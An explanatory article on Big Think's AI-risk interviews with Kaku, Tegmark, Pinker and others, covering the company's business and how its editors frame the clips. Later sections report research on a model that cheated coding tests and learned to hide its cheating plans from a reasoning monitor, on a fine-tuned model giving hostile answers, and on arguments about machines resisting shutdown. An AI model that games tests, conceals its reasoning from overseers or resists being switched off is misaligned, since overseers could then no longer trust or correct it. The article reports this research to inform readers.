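# Big Think's video interviews on the dangers of AI

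## Big Think, its interview format and its audience

Big Think is an American publisher of filmed interviews with experts. Peter Hopkins and Victoria Montgomery-Brown founded it in 2007, and it now publishes videos on YouTube and its own website, along with columns, newsletters and training courses. Its subjects range from cosmology to happiness. Since the 2010s, one recurring subject has been the danger of artificial intelligence (AI), specifically whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves and what might happen if they could not. The physicists Michio Kaku and Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Sam Harris have all appeared in its videos on the question. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed it in an interview for Freethink, a publication with the same owner.

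Big Think's staff decide which parts of an interview viewers see, what to title the video and what text to put beside it.

### From start-up to Big Think Media

Hopkins and Montgomery-Brown had both worked on Charlie Rose's television interview programme. In 2006, when YouTube was about a year old, they were helping Google Video to digitise the programme's old tapes. In *She legitimized online videos*, an interview with the podcaster Andrew Warner, Montgomery-Brown recalled pitching the company to the investor Peter Thiel in his New York apartment. She said Thiel liked the idea because online video had so much junk that anything built on knowledge would stand out. The other backers included David Frankel, who led the investment, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The founders raised $1.4 million in 2007 and spent much of it on cameras, web developers and the bigthink.com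 address. The site launched in 2008 with video only. It added written pieces in 2009, and Kaku was among the first bloggers.

Freethink Media, a publisher of documentaries and articles about new technology, later bought the company, probably between late 2020 and late 2021, though the evidence for those dates is indirect. The Science of Success (2020), a business podcast, still introduced Montgomery-Brown as chief executive in October 2020, but she could have stayed on under a new owner. The Org's staff profile *Hannah M Weber* lists a Freethink video editor as starting work on Big Think in December 2021. Big Think's *Our Mission* names Freethink Media as the owner but doesn't give the year of the sale.

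The parent company, Freethink Media, has since taken Big Think's better-known name, and its corporate site is now titled Big Think Media. Big Think's *Who we are* page lists Chandler Tuttle as chairman and chief executive. The board includes Nick Dunn, senior vice president for media investments at Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded.

In a newer version of Big Think's *Our Mission*, the staff describe the future as something to build and not to fear, and add, "This is not a home for doomers, cynics, or know-it-alls." In arguments about AI, "doomer" is a nickname for someone who expects the technology to end in catastrophe, but the passage does not mention AI and may be aimed at pessimists of every kind. The channel still carries warnings about AI, such as Harris's recent video on the risks of "God-like AI". The Kaku and Tegmark clips are older than the statement,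 so it cannot explain how the editors handled them.

### Making and packaging a clip

Big Think became known for clips, short videos edited from longer interviews with one expert. Montgomery-Brown told Warner that a guest might sit for an hour in front of a plain white backdrop while two or three cameras filmed from different angles. The interviewer was in the room but out of the guest's direct sight. The founders borrowed an idea for this setup from the documentary maker Errol Morris, whose Interrotron places a live image of the interviewer over the camera lens, so that a guest looking at the interviewer's face also looks straight at the viewer.

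Big Think's founders wanted to leave the interviewer out of the finished film. This makes the clips direct, but it is a drawback when the subject is contested, because viewers can't tell whether the interviewer raised an objection or asked for evidence. The clips also present predictions of human extinction in the same calm close-up as advice on making decisions.

Editors then divide the hour by subject. Montgomery-Brown said guests liked this because people were likely to watch a short clip to the end. One of Kaku's sessions became three clips, on future inventions, whether mankind will destroy itself, and how to stop robots from killing us. His website announced them in *What's New @ Big Think*. Most videos on Big Think's *Michio Kaku* page run between two and six minutes, though one runs 42 minutes. The AI interviews usually run three to eight minutes.

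Once a clip is cut, Big Think's staff give it a title and write an editors' introduction, which appears with the video on the website or on YouTube. Readers can easily mistake this text for the speaker's own view. The introduction to *How to Stop Robots From Killing Us* begins by saying that machines may well match human intelligence by the end of the century, even if "the Singularity" (a supposed moment when machine progress outruns human understanding) is bogus. It attributes only the closing remark, about fighting fire with fire, to Kaku. The editors go further in the text for one of Tegmark's clips, about an imagined "Robojudge" that hands out prison sentences without explaining them, where they write in their own voice that "we need regulation now before we create something we can't control". A reader would have to watch the clip to find out whether Tegmark agrees.

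The same text recommends Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* as "a must-read if you're interested in the subject". Clips often appear when a guest has a book to promote, so they tend to present its thesis when the author is most eager to sell it. Kaku, for instance, came back to the studio to discuss *The Future of the Mind*. Montgomery-Brown told Warner that Big Think did not pay its guests, so publicity was presumably part of what they got out of an hour-long interview.

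A compilation is a longer video that the editors assemble from clips of several speakers. The best-known example on AI is Big Think's *Is AI a species-level threat to humanity?* (2020), whose YouTube description puts Elon Musk "in one corner" and Pinker in another, like boxers. The editors create the exchange by placing one recording after the next, and the speakers are not answering one another.

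Big Think's videos have since grown longer. *Big Think YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page from the YouTube tracking firm vidIQ, put the average length at 38 minutes in May 2025. That average must mainly reflect recent uploads, because the archive contains thousands of short clips. Full interviews now run an hour or more and are divided into timed chapters instead of separate clips. Harris's AI video falls between the two forms, since it has chapters but the last one starts a little after nine minutes.

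### How the company earns its money

At the start Big Think had no audience to offer ordinary advertisers, so it sold sponsorship instead. Companies such as Intel paid to have their names next to interviews that Big Think would have filmed anyway, an arrangement Montgomery-Brown compared to American public television. She told Warner that Big Think never made advertorials, which are advertisements made to look like editorial content. SAP and General Electric were among the first sponsors, through a deal in which MSNBC distributed the videos. Pfizer later sponsored a live event on scientific breakthroughs. Montgomery-Brown said the event appealed to Pfizer because outside experts gave the company credibility that its own scientists could not.

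When sponsorship income dropped, the company started Big Think Edge, a library of video lessons that employers license for staff training. Individuals could subscribe for about $50 a year. By the time of Warner's interview, subscriptions supplied roughly three quarters of revenue and advertising the rest. This makes it less likely that Big Think gives its AI videos alarming titles because it depends on clicks for income. vidIQ estimated that the channel earned between $17,700 and $53,000 a month in 2025, which would cover little of the expense of running a training business, an events team and a film studio. But a large public channel helps sell the courses, so the staff still have reason to want viewers.

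Big Think's business still has the same parts under new names, plus a paid membership. The training business is now called Big Think+. Big Think seeks a "presenting sponsor" for its main interview series on its 2026 advertising page, and offers companies sponsorship of its monthly themed issues, including "The Philosophers of AI" in May and "The Age of Robotics" in October.

Big Think also makes films for clients, so its editorial and paid work need to be distinguished carefully. On *Ideas move the world*, a page for brands and foundations, the company offers documentaries, articles and "expert interviews", and promises to "seamlessly integrate our partners' messaging" into its content. Examples include a film for the drone-delivery company Zipline and an interview with the chief executive of Axon, which makes the Taser. None of the examples on the page is about the dangers of AI.

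Big Think labels at least some of its work for clients. The description of a video with the film-maker Dhar Mann, on personal setbacks, begins with a notice that Big Think made it "in partnership with Unlikely Collaborators", one of the clients on the company's list. The description of Harris's AI video has no such notice. The video opens with a sixteen-second advertisement for Ground News, a service for comparing news coverage, but advertising on a video is different from commissioning it, and there is no sign that a client paid for any of the AI clips.

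### How many people watch

The company's own figures for its audience, and one outside count, are as follows.

| Date | Audience | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 20 million YouTube views since the channel began | Big Think |
| 28 May 2025 | 7.9 million YouTube subscribers; 898.5 million views since the channel began | vidIQ |
| 2026 | 13 million followers on social media; 12.8 million video views a month | Big Think's company page |
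| 2026 | More than 20 million readers and viewers a month on all platforms | Big Think's advertising page |

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. A follower may never watch, and one person may follow on several platforms or account for several views. The figures on the 2026 company page are also older than its date suggests, because an earlier version of the page, under the name Freethink Media, has the same 13 million and 12.8 million.

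Outside data from vidIQ give some support to the company's claims. They show that the channel gained about 10 million views in the thirty days to 28 May 2025, which is consistent with a total of 12.8 million across all platforms and with the "10M+" monthly views that Big Think advertises for its main interview series. Freethink, which is relevant to Russell's interview, is smaller and reported 2.9 million followers and 9.1 million monthly video views on the same older page.

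These totals cover every subject, and AI is a small part of an archive that already held more than 12,000 clips in 2012. Dividing vidIQ's total by the 9,420 videos then on the channel gives a mean of about 95,000 views per video. A few very popular videos can raise this mean far above what most videos get, so it doesn't indicate how many views any particular video received. The totals don't show how many people watched Kaku, Tegmark or Harris on AI, and ranking those videos by audience would require dated view counts for each one.

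### The terms the speakers use

A clip of a few minutes leaves little time to define terms. The futurist Michael Vassar begins one for Big Think by warning that if anyone invents "greater than human artificial general intelligence" without due caution, human extinction is "all but certain". According to the editors' summary, Vassar sees a greater risk in the lack of social and intellectual frameworks that would let experts make their discoveries known quickly and convincingly. A newcomer would need to understand several ideas before judging either claim.

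*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. *Superintelligence* is a machine far better than people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Nate Soares defined it slightly differently, as a machine better than the best humans at every mental task, in a debate included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of such machines.

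The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the resulting rapid progress an *intelligence explosion*. The argument depends on each improvement making the next one easy enough to keep the process going, which critics dispute.

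*Deep learning* is the method behind most modern AI. Engineers build a large network of simple computing units and train it on data, adjusting the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. The network's behaviour comes from this training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so engineers cannot find out what a trained system will do in a new situation simply by reading the program.

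*Alignment* means getting a machine to pursue the goals that people actually want it to pursue. This is difficult partly because an instruction can leave out things that its author took for granted, and partly because a system may learn some other goal that happened to produce good results during training. The *control problem* is the broader question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Alignment is one answer. Others, such as limiting what a machine can reach or keeping the ability to switch it off, are meant to protect people even if alignment fails.

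## Michio Kaku's early clips and Max Tegmark's interviews on Life 3.0

Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City University of New York, recorded the interview for *How to Stop Robots From Killing Us* on 29 September 2010. The clip probably came out within weeks, since Kaku announced it in *What's New @ Big Think* alongside blog posts on that autumn's science news, such as NASA's WMAP space probe ending its main mission. Tegmark's clips followed about seven years later, around the publication of his book *Life 3.0*. Kaku talked about robots with murderous thoughts, while Tegmark, also a physicist, worried about machines that do great harm without any ill will.

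### Kaku's shut-off chip

Big Think published the full session as well as the clips, so readers can see the questions that prompted Kaku's remarks. The interviewer, Paul Hoffman, asked whether he believed in the coming singularity, and Kaku eventually answered "I don't know". He recalled a conference where a reporter had asked leading AI researchers when machines would become smarter than people. Their estimates ranged from 20 years to 1,000, and some said never. Big Think's transcript places the conference in "Sylmar", but Kaku almost certainly said Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where a panel of AI researchers met in February 2009 to discuss the long-term future of their field.

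Kaku's doubts were mostly about hardware. He thought that people who named a date, such as 2029, were relying on Moore's law, which he described as computer power doubling every 18 months. The pattern had held for about a century if one counted hand-cranked calculators, but he expected physical limits to end it. As transistors shrink, chips overheat and electrons leak out. He said the silicon era would end in 10 to 15 years and that none of the possible replacements, such as quantum or DNA computers, was ready.

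Manufacturers still make AI chips from silicon in 2026. Kaku also did not mention deep learning, which took off two years after the interview and accounts for much of the progress since.

He then ranked machines against animals. In 2010 they were as smart as insects, he said, and they would become as smart as mice, then dogs and cats, and finally monkeys "probably by the end of the century". Machines have not progressed in this order. Language models can now write software and prove theorems, while robots still struggle with physical tasks that a monkey finds easy.

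Kaku thought the danger would start at the monkey stage, because monkeys make their own plans and don't have to listen to people. His safeguard was a chip in the robot's brain that would shut it off if it had murderous thoughts. He compared this to the Three Laws of Robotics, the novelist Isaac Asimov's rules for his fictional robots, the first of which forbids them to harm people. The comparison is loose, because Asimov's laws are part of how a robot decides what to do, whereas Kaku's chip shuts a robot down after its decisions have gone wrong.

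The chip would work only if engineers could recognise a murderous thought inside a machine, and if a machine clever enough to make its own plans left the chip alone. Kaku didn't discuss either problem in the interview.

Kaku doesn't seem to have thought the matter urgent. When Hoffman asked how likely mankind was to destroy itself, he talked about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and a runaway greenhouse effect, but did not mention machines. Big Think's editors made him sound more certain than he was. They wrote that machines may well match people by the end of the century, but he had only called this conceivable if engineers could solve the technical problems, and a few sentences later he guessed that machines would match monkeys. The editors also credit him with a remark about fighting fire with fire that does not appear in the transcript. Big Think's summary alongside the transcript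 is closer to what he said, since it includes both the chip and his doubts about Moore's law.

### Tegmark and the Breakout program

Tegmark first became known for his work in cosmology and has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2004. By 2017 he was also doing deep learning research there and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Discussion Panel*, recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines on 24 August 2017, he said that *Life 3.0* would come out "on Tuesday", 29 August. He uses the term "Life 3.0" for life that can redesign both its body and its mind. He counts people as Life 2.0 because they can reshape their minds by learning but have little power over their bodies.

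Big Think's *Max Tegmark* page lists four clips on AI, each three to five minutes long. The clips' pages are undated, but the editors promote *Life 3.0* in all four introductions, so the clips probably date from the second half of 2017 or soon after.

In Big Think's *What it will take for AI to surpass human intelligence*, Tegmark defines intelligence as how good something is at accomplishing complex goals. His example is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play old video games. PBS's *How computers learned to beat Atari video games* (2015) covered the same system, which played games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console.

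One of those games was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Nobody told the program the rules, or even that it was playing a game. It received the score and numbers for the colours on the screen, and sent back numbers that stood for key presses. At first it pressed keys more or less at random, and training then made it more likely to repeat whatever had led to more points.

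Tegmark watched DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, demonstrate the result. At first the program lost all the time, then it became better than Tegmark, and finally it found a strategy that astonished him. It kept aiming at the upper left corner until it made a hole in the wall, and the ball then bounced around behind the bricks, scoring many points. Tegmark says the programmers didn't know this strategy because they hadn't played the game very much. Skilled players had used it for years, but it was new to the program's makers, which is enough to support Tegmark's claim that a learning system can outdo the people who built it.

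Tegmark then extrapolates much further from the program, which ran on hardware that fits on a desk. He thinks it plausible that the world's biggest computers, with "a couple of more decades" of better algorithms, could treat life as a game and do everything better than people. But life, unlike Breakout, has no score, so somebody has to decide what the machine should count as winning. That is the hard part of Tegmark's own argument in the clip about ants and taxis. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so no single network had the breadth he was describing.

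The prediction has held up better than the analogy. Less than ten years later, one model can write essays, programs and proofs. But its breadth comes largely from training on human writing, and much less from learning from scratch to maximize a score.

Big Think's editors write that Tegmark played Breakout with the computer, but he only watched. They also tell viewers that the phone or computer in front of them can already "outsmart you many times over", although Tegmark says in the clip that no machine yet has the breadth of human intelligence. The editors also added the suggestion that viewers swap Breakout for nuclear warheads or world hunger.

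### The Robojudge and the black box

Nobody wrote the Breakout strategy into the program, so nobody could have found it by reading the code. That hardly matters in a game, but it does matter for Tegmark's Robojudge, a future machine that sentences someone to ten years in prison and, when the prisoner asks why, can only reply that it processed a lot of data and this was the result.

IBM's Deep Blue, an older kind of AI that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves using rules and calculations that its engineers had largely designed, so they could explain in general terms why it preferred one move to another. Engineers can't do that for a deep-learning network. People call it a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't readily follow what happens in between.

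Big Think's *Can We Ever Trust Man-Made AI?*, a repost from the online magazine Orbiter, includes the same clip along with the editors' call for "regulation now". In the clip, Tegmark argues that people shouldn't hand decisions about liberty or safety to systems whose workings they can't follow, but he does not ask for regulation. The editors also wrongly describe the black box as a style of code "built solely to become smarter". Engineers train a network to do better at some task, and the opacity is a by-product.

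Tegmark would not necessarily object to regulation. In October 2015 he told the journalist David Pogue, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, that the first company to develop superhuman intelligence would gain huge power over humanity's future without anyone having voted for it. But the remedy he has worked on himself is technical. He has since written, for the Future of Life Institute, that the best hope for beneficial AGI involves replacing black-box networks with "intelligible intelligence", and that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it was beneficial. His research group looks for ways to turn networks into systems that people can understand, for instance by extracting formulas from them.

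A Robojudge built on a current language model would give the prisoner several pages of fluent reasons, but it would be hard to know whether those reasons had produced the sentence. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked into this kind of mismatch between a model's explanations and its internal workings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing some of the steps inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is far more than anyone could see inside a network of this size in 2017, but too little to rely on when reviewing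 a Robojudge's decisions on appeal.

### Ants, a taxi and three tasks

In another clip from the same set, Tegmark complains that Hollywood makes people worry about the wrong thing. The danger he sees is competence in a machine whose goals differ from ours, rather than malice. He says he doesn't hate ants or go out of his way to step on them, but if he were in charge of building a hydroelectric dam and found an anthill in the valley to be flooded, it would be "tough luck for the ants". Pogue had printed almost the same story two years earlier, so the example was already well practised.

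Kaku's chip would be no use here. The engineer flooding the valley has no murderous thoughts for it to detect.

The example shows that a powerful agent can do terrible harm through indifference, but not that machines will be indifferent. Ants didn't make the engineer, whereas people build the machines and can try to choose their goals. Tegmark accepts this and offers babies as the hopeful case. They live safely among far more intelligent beings because their parents' goals are in line with theirs. But parents evolved to care about their children, and engineers would have to produce that concern in a machine on purpose.

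He divides the job into three tasks. The machine has to understand people's goals, adopt them, and retain them as it becomes more intelligent.

Tegmark illustrates understanding with a self-driving taxi told to get to the airport as fast as possible. The passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, and the taxi replies that this is exactly what the passenger asked for. A human driver would have understood the passenger's unstated wishes. He illustrates adoption with children, who, as parents know, can understand a rule without following it. For retention, he notes that his own sons have grown less keen on Lego with age, and he does not want machines to lose interest in looking after humanity in the same way.

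Big Think's editors included the first two tasks in their introduction but left out the third. They also wrote that we should be more afraid of "the next few years" than of a robot uprising. Tegmark gives no such timetable, and talks instead about what would follow "if machines ever surpass us". He compares our position then to that of tigers now, which have less power than people because they are less intelligent. A viewer who attributed the editors' date to Tegmark could reasonably have decided by about 2020 that he had been wrong.

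### How the three tasks look in 2026

The taxi example is the most dated part of Tegmark's argument. He said that a machine lacks a human driver's background knowledge "unless we explicitly teach it that". Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from human writing, without anyone having to list what passengers want. A current model told to reach the airport as fast as possible will normally assume that the passenger doesn't want to arrive sick or followed by police.

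Adoption has gone less smoothly. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a clear case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They were training a model on programming tasks graded by automatic tests. The model learned to cheat, for instance by making the program stop before all the tests had run, which counted as a pass. Like many recent models, it wrote out its reasoning before acting, and there it sometimes openly planned to cheat. This looks like a failure of adoption, because the model understood the task and took a shortcut anyway.

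The researchers had a second model read the first model's reasoning, and it caught far more of the cheating than when it could see only the first model's actions. They then tried penalising the first model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing such plans down but kept cheating, and the second model missed most of it. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning, even though this means accepting some models whose reasoning contains open plans to misbehave.

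Retention is harder to judge. Developers usually freeze a model's network before releasing it, so its goals do not fade during use as a child's interest in Lego does. But the goals can shift when somebody trains the model further, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. Afterwards, though it had not been trained to do so, the model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

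Tegmark's list also doesn't account for machines that adopt the wrong goals. A machine that held firmly to a mistaken goal would be harder to correct, so retaining goals is good only if they are the right ones. Russell's proposal that machines should stay uncertain about what people want starts from this problem.

### From human level to superintelligence

The remaining clip is Big Think's *Superintelligence: How A.I. will overcome humans*. It is almost certainly the one Big Think lists as "A sobering thought to anyone laughing off the thought of robot overlords", because the editors use the phrase "a sobering thought" in their introduction and the other three listings fit the other three clips.

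Tegmark began by explaining why a single number such as IQ can't capture intelligence. Nobody would expect one "Athletic Quotient" to predict every Olympic gold medal, and similarly a machine may be superb at multiplication or the board game Go and useless at everything else. He acknowledged that a machine learning program might then need tens of thousands of pictures to tell cats from dogs, while a child can sometimes learn what a cat is from seeing one. He thought this was partly because people build a model of the whole world as well as recognising patterns. That weakness has since shrunk a great deal. Current models can often learn a new task from a few examples, though only after an enormous amount of training.

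He then illustrates Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with a story from *Life 3.0* about a computer called Prometheus, which has much more hardware than a human brain but poor software. Once it reaches human-level intelligence, it rewrites its software to become more intelligent, then does so again a few minutes later, and after days or weeks it is far more intelligent than people. This speed depends on the story's assumptions that Prometheus already has all the hardware it needs and that each rewrite takes only minutes, whereas training a leading model in 2026 still takes developers weeks or months of computing.

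Tegmark draws on physics to answer people who think all this is science fiction. He says that intelligence is a kind of information processing by particles, and that no law of physics reserves it for living things or limits it to the human level. The size of the birth canal limits human brains, but machines have no such constraint. This is a good argument against the idea that superintelligence is impossible, but it has no bearing on how soon it might come or how quickly a machine could improve itself. Tegmark says "a good fraction" of leading researchers think AGI might take a few decades. He is more confident that machines that reached human level would be very unlikely to stop there.

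The editors begin their introduction by stating that AI "can't tell the difference between a cat and a dog", but in Tegmark's own example the program learns to do so after enough pictures. They blame AI's limits on its not having learned to "self-replicate its own intelligence", an explanation he never gives. The teaching-materials site Lesson Planet also offers the clip for grades 6 to 11, roughly ages 11 to 17, as Big Think's *Machines playing God*. Its description leaves out the sentence about cats and dogs but keeps the one about self-replication.

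## The 2020 compilation on whether AI threatens the species

At the end of June 2020, Big Think released *Is AI a species-level threat to humanity?*, which the editors assembled mostly from old interviews, including several of Tegmark's from 2017. It opens with Kaku predicting that the AI industry will outgrow the car industry and closes with Pinker saying that intelligent machines needn't want power.

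### Who speaks, and for how long

A rough word count of the transcript that Big Think published gives these shares.

| Speaker | Words | Origin of the footage |
|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach, cognitive scientist | 680 | Big Think interview |
| Max Tegmark | 525 | Big Think interviews |
| Luis Perez-Breva, professor at MIT | 480 | Big Think interview |
| Michio Kaku | 240 | Big Think interview |
| Elon Musk | 225 | Borrowed, partly from a documentary |
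| Steven Pinker | 215 | Big Think interview |
| Sophia, a humanoid robot | 175 | Big Think video |
| Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist | 75 | Unclear |
| "DeepMind demo" | 60 | Apparently the same documentary |
| Bill Gates | 35 | Borrowed |
| Stephen Hawking | 16 | Borrowed |

The editors introduce Musk and Pinker as two boxers, but together they speak only about a sixth of the words. Bach speaks more than the two of them combined, and he and Perez-Breva talk mainly about work and useful tools. Hawking, who says AI could end the human race, had died two years before the compilation was released.

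Russell is probably in the compilation, though it doesn't name him. The "DeepMind demo" passage describes a program that wakes up like a newborn baby in front of an Atari game. The same words appear in the dialogue list for The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), a documentary in which Russell says them at a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute. Big Think's editors ended the passage just before his punchline, that parents whose baby had mastered 40 video games by its first afternoon would be terrified and send it back. The compilation uses his warning as a neutral explanation of how the program learns.

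At least three of Musk's lines in the compilation match lines in the same documentary. He says that narrow AI will lead to lost jobs and better weapons but that only "digital super intelligence" threatens the species, and he asks why nobody regulates something more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He explains why a superintelligence would hurt people only in the documentary, using a version of the ants story in which people are building a road.

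The robot Sophia speaks four times, mostly as the optimist, and compares Musk's warning to old fears about the printing press. These are presumably its makers' opinions, since National Geographic reported that the robot answers journalists from prewritten trees of responses. The magazine also quoted LeCun's 2018 remark that an "interview" with Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic. The video's editors still counted Sophia among its "great minds", and LeCun himself appears a few speakers later to explain neural networks.

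### Self-awareness and the missile

Kaku says machines will become dangerous at a "tipping point", when they become self-aware. He describes today's robots as adding machines that do what people program them to do, but says later ones may work out their own goals once they realise they aren't human. He held a similar position in 2010, when he worried about machines as clever as monkeys because monkeys make their own plans.

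Tegmark appears to answer him, though Tegmark was speaking about consciousness in general and had recorded the passage years earlier. He argues that someone running from a heat-seeking missile cares only about what it does, not whether it feels like anything to be the missile. He concludes that people who feel safe because they think future AI won't be conscious are making a mistake.

Kaku and Tegmark can't both be right about what to watch for. On Kaku's view, a laboratory building more powerful systems should test for self-awareness and can continue until it finds some. On Tegmark's view, a negative result wouldn't show that a system was safe, because a machine with no inner life could still do terrible damage. In his original interview, Big Think's *The Meaning of Life*, Tegmark says what to check instead, which is whether the machine's behaviour is aligned with your goals. The editors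 cut that sentence from the compilation, so viewers hear what Tegmark rejects without hearing his alternative.

Kaku may have been referring to a machine's information about itself rather than to feelings. A machine with such information could plan around an off switch or behave well only during tests, which would matter even to someone who agrees with Tegmark. But Kaku's example, a robot that knows it is a robot, is too weak a sign of danger. Current language models correctly report that they are AI systems, largely because developers train them to, and nobody treats this as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Tegmark's advice to look at behaviour has held up better.

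Tegmark calls consciousness "both irrelevant and incredibly important", but the cuts also leave the compilation with very little about why it is important. In the full interview he says that nothing can be good or bad unless somebody experiences it, and that people would need to know whether a machine is conscious before deciding whether to feel guilty about switching it off. He also suggests testing a theory of consciousness by putting a person in a brain scanner, having software based on the theory predict what that person is aware of, and dropping the theory if the person says the prediction is wrong.

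### Good's argument and the speed of AI research

Tegmark returns a few speakers later with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and adds that machines might build their successors "thousands or millions times faster" than engineers do. He calls building AI a "narrow task", so the process could start with a machine that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else.

The claimed speed is harder to defend. If machines did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only ten times faster. A thousandfold gain would require machines to do 99.9% of the work instantly, and some of that work is waiting for experiments to finish.

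Tegmark attributes the estimate of "a few decades" until AGI to leading researchers. It dates from around 2017, so if "a few" means two or three, AGI would arrive between roughly 2037 and 2047. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported similar dates from a panel polled in April and May. The panel was asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

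Measurements of what AI can already do suggest faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend held, models would manage tasks of a working month within about ten months, and of a working year in under two years. But the trend may well not hold, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which many jobs don't have.

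OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is closer to a direct test of Good's argument, because it concerns AI doing AI research. In October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Because of these gaps, people still set much of the pace, so this isn't yet the runaway process that Good described. But the rate doubled in seven months, so the panel's dates look late for AI research, even if some other occupations take until the 2040s.

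### A partner, or a corporation

Perez-Breva thinks people have watched too many Terminator films. He describes using a search engine as a very narrow conversation, in which users spend much of their time guessing the right keywords, then make sense of the results on their own and come back for more. He wanted a computer that could reason with people about subjects they didn't know. Chatbots now do this every day, and he came closer than anyone else in the compilation to describing how most people would use AI over the next few years.

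Perez-Breva is less convincing about jobs. He compares AI to Henry Ford's mass production, which created work nobody had imagined and, he says, the middle class. But people found new work after Ford because there was plenty that machines couldn't do, and AGI would by definition be able to do the intellectual part of any new job. He says that replacing people isn't the "real purpose" of AI, but employers can still use it that way. He partly accepts this in a passage of the original interview, Big Think's *Will AI result in mass unemployment or a new middle class?*, that the editors left out of the compilation. He says there that companies which automate jobs without creating others are only cutting costs, and he blames their lack of imagination.

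Bach's argument lost more in the editing. His original clip for Big Think begins by claiming that fearing a powerful AI is "exactly the same question" as fearing big corporations. He argues that a corporation is already a sort of intelligent agent. It borrows people to make its decisions, has goals that differ from theirs, usually outlives them and is very hard for one person to fight. He says most AI will be systems that run organisations like these, not little robots that clean floors. The compilation starts his clip after the comparison, so it mentions corporations with little explanation.

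Russell made much the same comparison that month on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Borrowing an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he described the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm that maximises profit, ignores the damage and has outwitted everyone who objected. Pinker, the other guest, gave a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm. Both accounts can be true. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a corporation depends on employees who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and a company run by machines would need far fewer of them.

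The editors introduce Bach's clip by saying AI could mistreat people "but no worse than big corporations already do", a reassurance Bach doesn't offer. He says that getting such systems to treat people well seems very hard and that the work has to start now, which puts him nearer to Tegmark than to Pinker.

Bach's contribution is the longest in the video, but he spends most of it on employment and says very little about extinction. He is cheerful about machines taking over work such as cleaning streets or working tills, but sees a difficulty in that jobs are also how society decides "how much bread you deserve". Some people propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Bach would prefer massive public employment, with the state paying people to teach, nurse, raise children or make art. He thinks America already produces enough to give everyone an extremely good life but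 hasn't worked out how to share it.

### Pinker's last word

Pinker's argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty.
2. Having that ability doesn't settle what the goals are.
3. Humans often combine intelligence with a craving for power because natural selection, which is competitive, produced both.
4. Engineers design machines, so a machine has no reason to want to subjugate anyone unless they give it that goal.

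He adds that there is already a highly intelligent being that tends not to want domination, "and they're called women". The joke supports the second step, which most people who worry about AI also accept. The fourth step is weaker, because a deep-learning system may pick up goals in training that nobody chose.

Pinker seems to settle the matter because he comes last, but no one else in the compilation says that intelligence brings a lust for power. Gates comes closest to the real worry when he says a superintelligence won't necessarily share our goals. Pinker did touch on this in his original Big Think clip, saying that if a system might work against our interests "through some oversight", engineers could build in a safeguard, as carmakers add airbags. The editors cut that as well. They had introduced the original clip by saying that with safeguards "we truly have nothing to fear", which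 is stronger than anything he said.

### Russell's reply

In the podcast, released on 15 June 2020, two weeks before the compilation, Pinker had to face the objection directly. He raised part of it himself, that any intelligent machine would try to stay switched on because it can't achieve a goal if it no longer exists. He called this fallacious, pointing out that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it in the toilet and that a bee dies when it stings, for the good of the colony. If a phone whined and disobeyed as its battery ran down, he said, "we wouldn't buy one".

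The iPhone is a poor example because it doesn't make plans, and the argument is about machines that do. The bee is a better example, but it is consistent with the argument, in which survival is only a means to a goal. A machine would give up survival whenever being destroyed served that goal. Pinker is right, though, that self-preservation doesn't follow from intelligence by definition.

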